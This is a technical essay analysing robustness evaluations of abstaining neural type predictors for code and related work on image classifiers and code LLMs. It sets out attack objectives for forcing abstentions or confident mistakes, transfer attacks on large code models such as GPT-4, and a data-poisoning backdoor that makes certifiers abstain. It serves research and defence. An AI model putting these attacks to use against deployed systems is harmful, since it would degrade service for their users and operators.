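Between the February version and the published one, Bielik and Vechev raised the search budget from 230 to 1,300 rewrites per input and added structural edits. The robustness of the GNT system that always answers fell from 83.8% to 62.3%. Their slides for ICML 2020, the conference that published the paper, still show the older results, with 84% robustness for their system and 4 to 50% for earlier models. In a talk elsewhere that year, Bielik reported 67% for the full method, in line with the published paper.

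A larger search would explain a fall in robustness. An input is robust only if the model passes every rewrite, so adding rewrites to a fixed list can lower the score but never raise it. Yet the LSTM's robustness rose from 4.2% to 44.9%. A larger search can't explain that, so something else must have changed too. There are several other differences:

- **Coverage and accuracy.** The full method answers fewer inputs in the published version but is more accurate on them. Both figures come from unmodified programs, so the search for harmful rewrites during evaluation can't have affected them. A stricter threshold would explain both.
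- **The effect of adversarial training.** In the ICML slides, robustness is 54% with standard training and 54% with adversarial training. In the published table, adversarial training helps every architecture, by up to 7 points.
- **The test inputs.** In the logs that Bielik and Vechev published with their code, the LSTM's evaluation covers the whole test set and the GGNN chain's only about a fifth as many positions.
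- **The evaluation script.** The LSTM's log has a row for inputs that the network gets wrong before any rewrite, and it lists 116,076 errors out of 0 inputs. That is the number of errors on all inputs, printed in the wrong row. The same row in the GGNN log is correct, with 3,087 out of 3,087, so the logs probably come from different versions of the script.

Testing on fewer positions can't explain the LSTM's improvement by itself. In the log with 4.19% robustness, only 5,077 positions in the whole test set are robust. A robustness of 44.95% on 25,120 positions would require about 11,300 robust positions, more than twice that number. The network, the rewrites or the way the script counts errors must have changed, but Bielik and Vechev don't say which.

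The full system's robustness advantage over the LSTM fell from about 80 points in February to 17 in the published version. Its advantage over an ordinary GNT fell less, from 29 points to 15. The published figures are the better estimate because the search is larger and the standard networks have three runs each. But a 40-point change in one baseline is still unexplained, so the absolute robustness figures may depend heavily on details of the evaluation.

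The abstaining GNT chain changed less under rewriting. Its survival rate fell from 95.86% to 90.0%, and its robust coverage fell from 37% to 26.4%. About 9 points of that 10.6-point drop in coverage come from the chain answering fewer unmodified inputs, and the rest come from the lower survival rate.

### What a random search misses

Bielik and Vechev's evaluation draws each rewrite at random and doesn't use the result of one to choose the next. If a fraction $r$ of random rewrites would make the model fail on some input, the chance that $n$ rewrites all miss the problem is

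$$(1-r)^n.$$

Suppose a network abstains only if a variable gets one particular name out of a vocabulary of 10,000. Even if every rewrite gave that variable a random name, 1,300 rewrites would miss that name 88% of the time, and 230 rewrites would miss it 98% of the time. If one rewrite in a thousand forces the network to abstain, 1,300 random rewrites will still fail to include one 27% of the time.

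A larger search would take little computing time. According to Bielik and Vechev's instructions, the evaluation takes about 15 minutes for the LSTM and 20 minutes for a graph network, so trying ten times as many rewrites would take a few hours. To find rare failures, though, a guided search would be much more efficient than a larger random one.

The evaluation also searches for rewrites that cause wrong answers rather than rewrites that lower the certainty score, so it records forced abstentions only when they happen to occur. The rates of 10.0% for the GNT chain and 23.9% for the GGNN chain are therefore lower bounds on the share of correct answers an attacker could suppress.

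### Two attacks on the selection function

An attack on the selection function would try to change $p_{\text{abstain}}$, the probability on the abstain label. The model abstains when this exceeds $1-h$, where $h$ is the threshold. To suppress a correct answer, an attacker should look for the rewrite that solves

$$\max_{\delta\subseteq\Delta(x)}\ p_{\text{abstain}}(x+\delta).$$

The attack succeeds once $p_{\text{abstain}}(x+\delta) > 1-h$. In the `parseInt` snippet, renaming `hex` raised $p_{\text{abstain}}$ for `v` from 0 to 0.6. With a threshold of $h = 0.9$, a rise to just over 0.1 would have been enough.

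To cause a confident mistake, the attacker needs a rewrite for which the most probable type is wrong and the model still answers:

$$\min_{\delta\subseteq\Delta(x)}\ p_{\text{abstain}}(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_i\,p_i(x+\delta)\neq y,$$

where $i$ ranges over the nine types and $y$ is the correct one. This attack succeeds once $p_{\text{abstain}}(x+\delta)\le 1-h$. It applies to inputs where the model first abstains as well as to those it answers correctly. *Playing it Safe* (2019) uses the same double condition to train image classifiers: an adversarial example has to make the classifier wrong without making it abstain.

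Raising the threshold $h$ makes it harder for an attack to cause a confident mistake but easier to force an abstention. In the renamed snippet, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would have kept the correct answer for `parseInt`, which scored 0.6. It would not have stopped the network from predicting "boolean" for the string, and it could have let through other mistakes.

Adversarial training gives the network some protection against confident mistakes and almost none against forced abstention. The reason is the abstention loss. Once the payoff has fallen to 1, the loss is

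$$\ell=-\log(p_y+p_{\text{abstain}}).$$

Suppose the model puts probability 0.95 on the correct type and 0.05 on "abstain". Its loss is zero. If a rewrite swaps the two numbers, the model abstains, but the loss is still zero. If a rewrite instead moves the 0.95 to a wrong type, the loss rises to about 3.0. Training on the rewrite with the largest loss will therefore pick rewrites that cause wrong answers and ignore those that only cause abstentions.

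With a payoff of 2, the swap would raise the loss by about 0.62, so training would push the network to keep answering. But a higher payoff also pushes it to answer when it is unsure. The forced abstentions in the breakdown are a predictable result of the objective used in training, since avoiding them would barely lower the loss.

### Searching for the rewrites

An attacker could start by changing the random search so that it keeps editing the rewrite with the highest $p_{\text{abstain}}$ so far, instead of drawing a new rewrite each time. This needs no gradients and works for structural edits as well as renames.

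Gradients can make the search for names faster. In Bielik's example, `hex` can be renamed to `color`, `i` or `tmp`. The attack replaces the name's embedding with a weighted mixture of the three, such as 0.45 of `color`, 0.20 of `i` and 0.35 of `tmp`, and uses the gradient to adjust the weights so that the loss increases. A mixture isn't a real name, so the attack then has to choose one of the three and check that it works. Replacing the loss with $p_{\text{abstain}}$ would make this a search for renamings that force the model to abstain.

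The attacker must also decide which parts of the program to edit. An attack by Srikant and colleagues from 2021 treats this as part of the same optimization problem, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, explain. Let $P$ be a program with $n$ tokens. For each token, $z_i$ is 1 if the attack edits it and 0 if not, and $u_i$ is the new token. The attack solves

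$$\min_{z,u}\ L\big((1-z)\cdot P+z\cdot u\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\le k,$$

so it can edit at most $k$ places. The original attack chooses $L$ to cause wrong answers. Setting $L=-p_{\text{abstain}}$ would make it search for forced abstentions instead. For confident mistakes, $L$ would be $p_{\text{abstain}}$, with the extra condition that the predicted type is wrong. Each choice of $z_i$ is all-or-nothing, so a small change in the attack can make the loss jump. Srikant and colleagues averaged the loss over random variations to smooth out these jumps, and their attack succeeded more often as a result.

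Bielik and Vechev note that gradients can't easily guide structural edits. In the same year, *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) combined gradients with structural edits. It allows an attacker up to $k$ semantics-preserving transformations, enumerates sequences of them, and uses gradients to choose the names that go into them. A guided attack on the selection function could therefore cover dead code and other structural changes too.

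Deleting links would limit both attacks. The same network outputs the types and the abstain label, so an edit with no path to the predicted node can't change the predicted type or $p_{\text{abstain}}$. But an attacker who knows which links remain can skip code that has no such path, as Bielik and Vechev's search does.

To make a chain abstain, an attack has to make every model in it abstain, so at each step it should raise $p_{\text{abstain}}$ in whichever model is currently most likely to answer. The annotations make gradients less useful, because an earlier model's output changes abruptly from a type to no type. The attacker would probably have to rerun the whole chain after each candidate edit.

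Computing gradients requires access to the model's parameters, but an attacker without access could try rewrites that work on a similar model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave five large language models programs that Srikant's attack had altered to fool a small network. The task was to choose a function's name from its code. The altered programs fooled GPT-4 in 21% of cases and the other models at least as often. It is an open question whether rewrites that force abstention transfer in the same way.

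### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Bielik and Vechev's system or an attack on its selection function. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) describes the system in one sentence as improving robustness by "learning to abstain if uncertain", and *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) lists it in the references.

*Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models* (2022) tested type prediction with CodeBERT, a transformer that had no option to abstain. The model got 62.88% of types right on new code from the projects it had trained on, 51.20% on other projects and 39.78% on adversarial programs. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the adversarial programs by 14.78 points, a much larger gain than any in Bielik and Vechev's table. However, the two measures differ, because robustness in that table requires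 a correct answer on all 1,300 rewrites of an input.

*Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) starts with programs for which a code language model predicts the right type, then applies edits that shouldn't affect the type, such as renaming variables, until the model's prediction fails type checking. The same procedure would test forced abstention if it stopped when the model abstained instead.

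Running such a test on the 2020 system would take little work, because Bielik and Vechev published model checkpoints, data and evaluation code. Their script already keeps a separate count of the inputs on which a model is correct and never abstains, so a researcher would mainly need to replace the random search.

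## What happens when forced abstention is counted as a failure

Researchers have mostly used image classifiers to test attacks that force abstention. In these experiments, the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Most studies count an abstention on a changed image as a success for the classifier, as Bielik and Vechev's robustness score does for programs.

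If forced abstention isn't counted as a failure, a model can look robust even when tiny changes to its input make it abstain. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues tested CCAT, an earlier method that trains a classifier to have low confidence on attacked images. On MNIST's handwritten digits, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of the unmodified images. For 75.5% of digits, it classified the original correctly and no attack that changed pixels by up to $\epsilon=0.4$ made it answer wrongly. But for 99.3% of digits, changing the pixels by 0.02 or less was enough to make it abstain.

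### A price for abstaining

To count such cases, Chen and colleagues define the total robust loss:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\epsilon}\ \max\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')\notin\{y,\text{abstain}\}\big],\ \ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=\text{abstain}\big]\cdot c\big(d(x,x')\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $d(x,x')$ is the largest change to any pixel, and $c(r)$ is the penalty, between 0 and 1, for abstaining after a change of size $r$. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1. $c(r)$ never increases with $r$, because a classifier should be able to classify a slightly changed image correctly, but abstaining may be the best response to a heavily changed one. For each image, the attacker causes a wrong answer if possible. Otherwise, the attacker uses the smallest change that forces an abstention, since that change gives the highest penalty.

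One possible penalty for abstaining is a step function, which equals 1 for changes up to some fraction of $\epsilon$ and 0 for larger changes. Another is a ramp, $c(r)=(1-r/\epsilon)^t$, where $r$ is the size of the change. With $\epsilon=0.3$ and $t=2$, the ramp penalty is 0.81 for a change of 0.03, 0.25 for a change of 0.15, and 0 for a change of 0.3.

The right penalty for abstaining depends on the application, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve rather than choosing one penalty. For each $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the curve gives the share of images that the classifier gets right after every change up to $\alpha\epsilon$ and either gets right or abstains on after every larger change up to $\epsilon$. At $\alpha=0$, an abstention is a failure only on the unmodified image. At $\alpha=1$, every abstention is a failure, so the curve ends at robust coverage. (For the chain of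 seven graph transformers, the two ends would be 29.3% and 26.4%.) The total robust loss for any penalty that falls as the change grows can be computed from the curve. For a linear ramp, it is 1 minus the area under the curve.

Basing the penalty for a forced abstention on distance makes less sense for programs. Distance could be the number of renamed variables, but that number is a poor measure of how hard the prediction has become. The network lost two correct answers after a single edit, the renaming of `hex`, whereas renaming ten variables that have no path to the predicted node changes nothing. The correct type also stays the same however many variables are renamed, so the answer is just as useful to a programmer. Robust coverage is therefore the more natural measure for label-preserving rewrites, because it counts a forced abstention as a full failure at every distance.

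### Abstaining near a decision boundary

Chen and colleagues' own method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), needs no abstain label. They train an ordinary classifier adversarially. At prediction time, CPR searches a small neighbourhood of the image for another image that the classifier puts in a different class, and abstains if it finds one. The search uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the neighbourhood.

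Suppose every image is at least $0.75\epsilon$ from the boundary between two classes, and CPR searches within $0.25\epsilon$. An attacker who moves an image by $\epsilon$ gets at most $0.25\epsilon$ past the boundary. The search then finds the original class, so CPR abstains. An image moved by less than $0.5\epsilon$ stays more than $0.25\epsilon$ from the boundary, so CPR answers correctly. A larger search radius prevents more wrong answers but lets smaller changes force an abstention.

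Chen and colleagues attacked CPR in two ways. Their inner attacks search for a small change that makes CPR abstain. Their outer attacks search for any change up to $\epsilon$ that produces a wrong answer without triggering an abstention. To succeed, an outer attack must make the classifier assign the same wrong class to the attacked image and the image that CPR's search returns. CPR's search has no usable derivative, so both kinds of attack need a workaround, and some substitute an approximation when computing gradients. In the final evaluation, the researchers tried every attack on every image and counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded.

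Estimates of robust coverage depended heavily on the choice of inner attack. On MNIST, three inner attacks gave estimates of 65.8%, 50.9% and 12.3% for an adversarially trained classifier with CPR. On a second classifier, trained with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, the same attacks gave 0.4%, 7.6% and 5.1%, in the same order. The first attack was therefore the weakest on the first classifier but the strongest on the second. Using only that attack on the first classifier would have overestimated its robust coverage more than fivefold. Bielik and Vechev's random search, which doesn't look for abstentions, could be off by a similar factor.

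CPR is itself very vulnerable to forced abstention on MNIST. With TRADES, it classified 95.8% of digits correctly in their original form and never misclassified them under attack, yet its robust coverage was at most 0.4%. This has little effect on the total robust loss because the attacks need fairly large changes, for which the penalty for abstaining is low.

The table gives the total robust loss of five methods, where lower is better. In the "free" columns, abstaining adds to the loss only when the image is unmodified. The "ramp" columns use $t=2$. RCD trains a network either to classify attacked images correctly or to detect them, and ATRR trains a separate confidence score.

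| Method | CIFAR-10, free | CIFAR-10, ramp | MNIST, free | MNIST, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.084 | 0.097 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 0.984 | 0.168 | 0.945 |
| RCD | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| ATRR | 0.512 | 0.518 | 0.088 | 0.107 |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.039 | 0.133 |

The ramp penalty changes CCAT's results completely but has very little effect on most of the other methods, because most of their loss comes from wrong answers. CPR has the lowest loss in three columns. On MNIST with the ramp penalty, it does worse than a plain threshold because it abstains on many heavily changed digits that other methods classify correctly.

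The first row shows an adversarially trained network that abstains when its confidence is low, which is the comparison missing from Bielik and Vechev's experiments. It beat all three methods that train the network's confidence or rejection. It also beat them on a third dataset, SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers. This makes it less likely that the abstain label itself makes the type predictor robust.

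The comparison changes when the attack is larger than the one used in training. On MNIST with $\epsilon=0.4$ instead of 0.3, the thresholded network failed on every digit, even when abstaining carried no penalty, while CCAT's loss was 0.245 and CPR's was 0.096. The closest equivalent for code would be a kind of edit that training didn't include.

### Training a classifier to abstain under attack

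Laidlaw and Feizi's method in *Playing it Safe* is closer to the type predictor, since their network has an abstain label and learns to use it during adversarial training. They penalize abstentions on unmodified images but not on attacked ones. Apart from a term that keeps the outputs from changing too steeply, one version of their loss is

$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\lambda\log\big(p_y(\tilde{x})+p_{\text{abstain}}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

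where $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked image and $\lambda$ sets the weight on robustness. The second term is the type predictor's abstention loss at a payoff of 1. The first is ordinary cross-entropy on the original image, which becomes very large if the network abstains on everything. Training can therefore use a payoff of 1 from the start.

They compared this with a baseline that abstains within a fixed distance of the decision boundary, much as CPR does. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

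| System | Correct on originals | Abstains on originals | Wrong on originals | Some attack causes a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, distance 0 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Baseline, distance 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Baseline, distance 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| Learned, λ = 1/2 | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| Learned, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
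| Learned, λ = 2 | 58.2% | 41.3% | 0.5% | 20.1% |
| Learned, λ = 4 | 54.3% | 45.3% | 0.4% | 13.9% |

No learned classifier in the table beats a baseline on both correct answers and attacks, so comparing them requires interpolating between rows. At 58.2% correct answers, a baseline would be wrong under attack on about 23% of images, compared with 20.1% for the learned classifier. This advantage is small, though the learned classifiers faced six attacks and the baseline only one. The advantage is clearer on unmodified images, where the learned classifier is wrong on 1.8% and the baseline on 7.0% when both abstain on about 30%.

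Laidlaw and Feizi also found that no single attack exposed every error. At $\lambda=1$, their weakest attack caused wrong answers on 13.5% of images, their strongest on 30.1%, and all six together on 35.8%. They did not measure how easily an attack could force an abstention. Their loss does not discourage forced abstentions, so their classifiers may well have the same weakness as CCAT.

Their loss assumes that every unmodified input has a label the network could learn to predict. This is reasonable for photographs of ten kinds of object, but it can fail for code. The type of `radix`, for example, is undetermined even in the unmodified program, and cross-entropy on that program would push the network to predict a type anyway.

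### What a wider abstain region costs

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that ordinary performance trades off against robustness, regardless of the method used to decide when to abstain. They consider two classes and a fixed decision boundary. The nominal error is the share of unmodified inputs on which the classifier is wrong or abstains. The adversarial error is the share of attacked inputs on which it gives a wrong answer.

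Now let the classifier also abstain in an extra region $E$. The two errors change by

$$\Delta e_{\text{nominal}}=P\big(x\in E,\ f(x)=y\big),\qquad \Delta e_{\text{adversarial}}=-P\big(\tilde{x}\in E,\ f(\tilde{x})\neq y\big)$$

where $f$ is the classifier's answer before the change. The nominal error goes up because the classifier withholds some correct answers, and the adversarial error goes down because it withholds some wrong ones. Nothing in this argument depends on pixels, distances or the number of classes, so it applies to a type predictor whose threshold rises. But it is little more than bookkeeping. It holds the predictor fixed, so it can't rule out a training method that improves both errors.

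Al Makdah and colleagues don't penalize abstaining on attacked inputs. If forced abstention counts as a failure, widening the abstain region can lower robust coverage but never raise it, because abstaining can't make a wrong answer correct. For a single fixed predictor, robust coverage is therefore highest when the model never abstains. The option to abstain can raise it only if it leads training to produce a better predictor.

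*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion because it also gives weight to wrong answers. It studies a one-dimensional classifier and people who change their inputs to get the result they want, such as malware designers. A classifier's owner who makes optimal use of the option to abstain is never worse off for having it, however large the penalty for abstaining. This is compatible with the point about robust coverage, since the owner can choose never to abstain if the penalty is too high.

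### Recovering the answer

An attacker who forces an abstention may not have destroyed the information needed for a correct answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows how to recover that answer, at least in principle. Suppose a classifier is right on an image $x$, and on every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ it is either right or abstains. An attacker then changes $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. The recovery procedure has two steps:

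1. Run the classifier on $\hat{x}$. If it answers, return the answer.
2. If it abstains, search within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any image on which the classifier answers, and return that answer.

The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. It also can't return a wrong answer, because any image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from $x$, and the classifier is never wrong within that distance. A classifier that can abstain and withstands attacks of size $\epsilon$ therefore yields one that always answers and withstands attacks of size $\epsilon/2$. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

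Searching all images within some distance is computationally intractable, so Tramèr uses the result to test whether published claims are plausible. One detector of attacked images was claimed to achieve 75% robustness on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9. That claim implies a classifier with 75% robustness at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Most of these detectors had not been evaluated against attacks designed to evade them, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

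The test assumes that extra computation at prediction time doesn't easily produce robustness. Tramèr doesn't prove this but cites evidence that robustness is limited by a lack of data rather than computation, and the procedure needs no extra data. Results with mathematical guarantees also fit the theory. The best certified classifier was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at $\epsilon=4/255$, and a certified detector was robust on 37% at $8/255$.

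### Undoing a renaming

Tramèr's argument leads to a stronger conclusion for renamings, derived below from the theorem. Nobody appears to have published or tested this derivation.

Consider renamings that replace identifiers defined in the snippet with distinct, unused names. Another such renaming can undo each of them, and two in a row amount to a single renaming. Let $x$ be a program with correct type $y$ at some position, and assume that

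$$f(x)=y\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(\rho(x))\in\{y,\text{abstain}\}\ \text{ for every renaming }\rho.$$

When an attacker submits $\rho(x)$ and the model abstains, the system tries further renamings $\sigma$ of the program it received until the model answers. Each program it tries, $\sigma(\rho(x))$, is also a renaming of $x$, so any answer must be $y$. The search must end, because one of the renamings restores $x$.

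The attacker can rename every variable, and the system still recovers the answer. For images, the theorem only covers attacks half as large, because two changes of size $\epsilon$ can add up to $2\epsilon$. Two renamings never add up to more than a renaming. (If the model is only reliable when at most $k$ variables change their names, the number of changed names works as a distance, and Tramèr's original theorem covers attacks on up to $k/2$ variables.)

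The length of the search depends on how many names the model accepts. In the worst case, the search has to try every combination of names, as an exhaustive robustness check would. For the four local names in the `parseInt` snippet and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is about $10^{16}$ combinations. Random search is much faster if many names work. When the model answers on 1% of renamings, 459 random tries have a 99% chance of finding one. Deleting links also shortens the search because it leaves fewer variables to search.

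Never being wrong on any renaming is a very demanding condition. The network in the running example doesn't meet it for the result of `substring`, which it labels "boolean" once `hex` becomes `color`. A test of 1,300 rewrites can't establish that a model meets it, because if one renaming in 10,000 produces a confident wrong answer, the test will usually miss it. But if the model abstains on all the others, a recovery search that tries 10,000 random renamings will find a wrong answer about 63% of the time.

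This is a serious problem because the system can't detect which abstentions an attacker forced, so it would also keep trying new names at a position such as `radix`, where abstaining is correct, until one produced an answer. A practical version would need to limit the number of tries or require several accepted renamings to agree.

The derivation can also test whether the type predictor's results are plausible. If the GNT chain were never wrong under renaming, searching could raise its robust coverage to at most 29.3% for these attacks. Ordinary networks that always answer already exceed 47%, so the chain's near-perfect robustness doesn't imply an implausibly good classifier, unlike the claims for 12 of the image detectors.

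Because renamings can be undone and combined, a consistency check like CPR's also works better for them than for images. For images, *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2022) shows that any defence based on checking the neighbourhood is too cautious. If an image is $1.5\epsilon$ from the decision boundary, no attack of size $\epsilon$ can change its class, but an attacker can move it to within $0.5\epsilon$ of the boundary, where a check with radius $\epsilon$ finds another class and the system abstains. But a program and its renamed version have the same set of possible renamings. A check that covers the whole set gives the same result for both, so no renaming can force the system to abstain.

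Replacing all local names with standard ones, such as `v1` and `v2`, gives the same protection with a single run of the model, but it discards any information the names carry about types. Trying many names keeps that information, but only helps if the model is reliable enough to ignore misleading names.

The derivation also covers changes to constants, provided the system knows which replacements keep the type. It doesn't extend easily to structural edits. An attacker can add dead code, and to undo this the system must recognise which code is dead, a problem that is undecidable in general. Bielik and Vechev's edits also add code without removing any, so a model that is reliable under their edits may not be reliable under the deletions a recovery search would need.

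### Attacks on the fallback

Searching for a better name is one example of a fallback, the procedure that takes over when a model abstains. Other systems ask a person or run a slower program. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, study attackers who want to trigger the fallback. If the model abstains on a share $a$ of inputs, the system's average usefulness and cost are

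$$u=(1-a)\,u_{\text{model}}+a\,u_{\text{fallback}},\qquad c=c_{\text{model}}+a\,c_{\text{fallback}}.$$

Suppose a prediction takes 10 milliseconds and a human review takes a minute. With an abstention rate of 1%, the average input takes 0.61 seconds. An attacker who raises the rate to 50% increases this to 30 seconds without causing any wrong answers.

One of their examples is an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. An attacker puts a harmless but unusual piece of code into a popular library. Every app that uses the library then needs a manual review, and the queue delays all new releases.

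The attack adds 1% more images to the training set, each with a random label and a small white square in the corner as a trigger. The random labels keep the network from learning a stable answer for images with the square. The system uses a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image could alter the prediction, and it abstains when the proof fails. On MNIST with adversarial training and $\epsilon=0.02$, the certifier succeeded on 92.3% of images with the square before the attack and 15.7% after it. On images without the square, its success rate fell only from 92.1% to 91.5%, so an ordinary evaluation would probably miss the attack. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023), the later version of the paper, reports that the trigger can make a model unavailable for up to 100% of inputs.

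The attack doesn't always cause abstentions. When the researchers trained the network with a method designed for certification and used $\epsilon=0.05$, the certifier still succeeded on 93.6% of images with the square. Accuracy on such images averaged 8.8% across the five values of $\epsilon$ they tested, so many of the certified answers must have been wrong.

Code models are exposed to this kind of attack because their training data often comes from public repositories, where anyone can publish. The motive depends on the application. A programmer gains nothing by making an editor's type predictor abstain, but someone hiding a vulnerability might want to overload the people who review a detector's uncertain cases.

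### Owners who want their model to abstain

The attacker can also be the company that runs the model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to be uncertain about them and sends them through a long review that many will abandon.

Their training method, Mirage, uses ordinary cross-entropy outside the targeted group. Inside the group, it trains the network towards a nearly uniform distribution that still favours the correct label:

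$$t(\text{correct label})=\varepsilon+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{C},\qquad t(\text{any other label})=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of labels and $\varepsilon$ is now a small bias, not the size of an attack. With nine labels and $\varepsilon=0.15$, the correct label gets a probability of 0.24 and each of the others 0.09. The network's top choice is still correct, so a check of its accuracy finds nothing wrong, but any reasonable threshold makes it abstain.

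An auditor can detect the manipulation from the confidence scores, because a model that is right almost every time should not have a confidence of 24%. Rabanser and colleagues have the auditor compare confidence with accuracy on a set of test inputs. The company supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows the scores came from the deployed model without revealing its parameters. The audit will miss the manipulation unless the test inputs include the targeted group.

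Such an audit would be harder to interpret for a type predictor with an accuracy target of 1.00, because the strict threshold makes even an honest version withhold many correct answers. An auditor would have to show that the model withholds more correct answers for some kinds of code than for others that are equally hard to predict.

### Inputs from an adversary among ordinary ones

In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) ask how well any learner can do if an adversary mixes its own inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner receives an input, answers or abstains, and then receives the correct label, without ever being told whether the adversary chose the input. Wrong answers always count as errors, but abstentions count as errors only on ordinary inputs.

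If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, the number of errors over $T$ rounds need only grow with $\log T$. Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge, the number of errors can grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, even for a very simple class of rules. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give about 14 errors in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

In their proof, the stream consists of about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks, and only one of them, chosen at random, contains ordinary inputs. Within each block, about one input in $\sqrt{T}$ has a positive label, and the learner can't predict which. If the learner abstains, the chance that the input was ordinary and the abstention counts as an error is about $1/\sqrt{T}$. If it answers "negative", it has about the same chance of being wrong. Either choice therefore adds about $1/\sqrt{T}$ expected errors per round, or $\sqrt{T}$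 over $T$ rounds. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, Edelman and Goel give a method whose errors grow roughly as $T^{2/3}$. Earlier work had shown that an attacker could defeat learners of such rules if they weren't allowed to abstain.

Some of these assumptions suit code. The adversary can't change the correct labels, which fits label-preserving rewrites, and a compiler could supply the label after each round. But the bounds require that some rule in a known class labels every input correctly, and nobody can guarantee this for a neural type predictor. They also treat a rewritten version of a programmer's own file as the adversary's input, so if the rewrite forces the learner to abstain, the abstention isn't counted as an error.

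## Abstention in code language models

A type predictor that chooses among nine labels can abstain by choosing a tenth, but a language model that writes programs doesn't choose from a fixed list. It can write the same correct program in thousands of ways, so the probability of any one version is a poor guide to whether it works. Recent systems therefore sample several programs from the model, run them, and check whether they behave alike.

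### Grouping programs by behaviour

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, present CodeRefuser, a system that decides whether a model should attempt a coding task at all. It has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 programs and 64 test cases for the task.
2. CodeRefuser deletes test cases that are probably invalid.
3. It runs every program on the remaining tests and groups the programs that give identical outputs on all of them.
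4. It abstains if no group contains a large enough share of the programs. A second version abstains if the entropy of the group sizes is too high, which means that the programs are scattered over many groups.

The second step matters because generated tests are often invalid. Suppose the task is to compute the n-th Fibonacci number and a test uses n = −1. One program raises an error, another returns 0, and a third calls itself until it crashes. All three are right on valid inputs but would end up in different groups. CodeRefuser therefore drops tests that crash too many programs, then drops the tests with the most varied outputs, up to a limit. Without the limit, it could also drop valid tests on which the programs disagree because the model can't solve the task, and the model would look more consistent than it is.

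The filter has three thresholds and the final decision has one. To set them, CodeRefuser needs tasks with trustworthy tests, from which it estimates the chance that three programs written by the model are all wrong. If $c$ of $n$ programs are correct, the estimate is

$$H@3=\binom{n-c}{3}\Big/\binom{n}{3}.$$

The risk of a task is $H@3$ if CodeRefuser accepts the task and 0 if it abstains. For each candidate combination of thresholds, the procedure averages this risk over the calibration tasks and tests the hypothesis that the true average exceeds a tolerance $\alpha$, normally 0.2. It keeps only the combinations for which it rejects that hypothesis. Because it tests many combinations, some could pass by luck, so each must meet a stricter standard. With 100 combinations and a permitted failure rate of 10%, a simple correction requires a p-value of at most 0.001. This method, called Learn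 Then Test, works for any model and any score.

### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 90%, the calibration yields thresholds that keep the average risk on future tasks at or below 0.2. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for three reasons.

The risk is calculated over three attempts at a task. If a model gets the task right with probability $p$ each time, all three attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^3$, which is below 0.2 once $p$ exceeds 0.415. CodeRefuser can therefore be right to accept a task even when more than half of the model's programs for it are wrong.

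Abstentions also count as zero risk, as they do in Bielik and Vechev's robustness score. If the limit on average risk is 0.2 and the system abstains on 30% of tasks, the average risk on the tasks it accepts can be as high as 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A system that abstains on everything meets the guarantee. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) avoids this problem by bounding the false discovery rate, the share of wrong programs among those the system returns.

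Finally, the bound applies to the average risk across accepted tasks. Zhou and colleagues also describe it as a 90% guarantee for any single task, which doesn't follow from a bound on the average. If one accepted task in five is certain to fail and the others are certain to succeed, the average risk is exactly 0.2.

Reported coverage is 70% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on MBPP, a set of nearly 1,000 short Python problems. A rule based on the model's token probabilities had to abstain on more than 80% of the problems to meet the same tolerance. Zhou and colleagues tested four models, all from 2023 and 2024, and a current model would solve many more of these problems.

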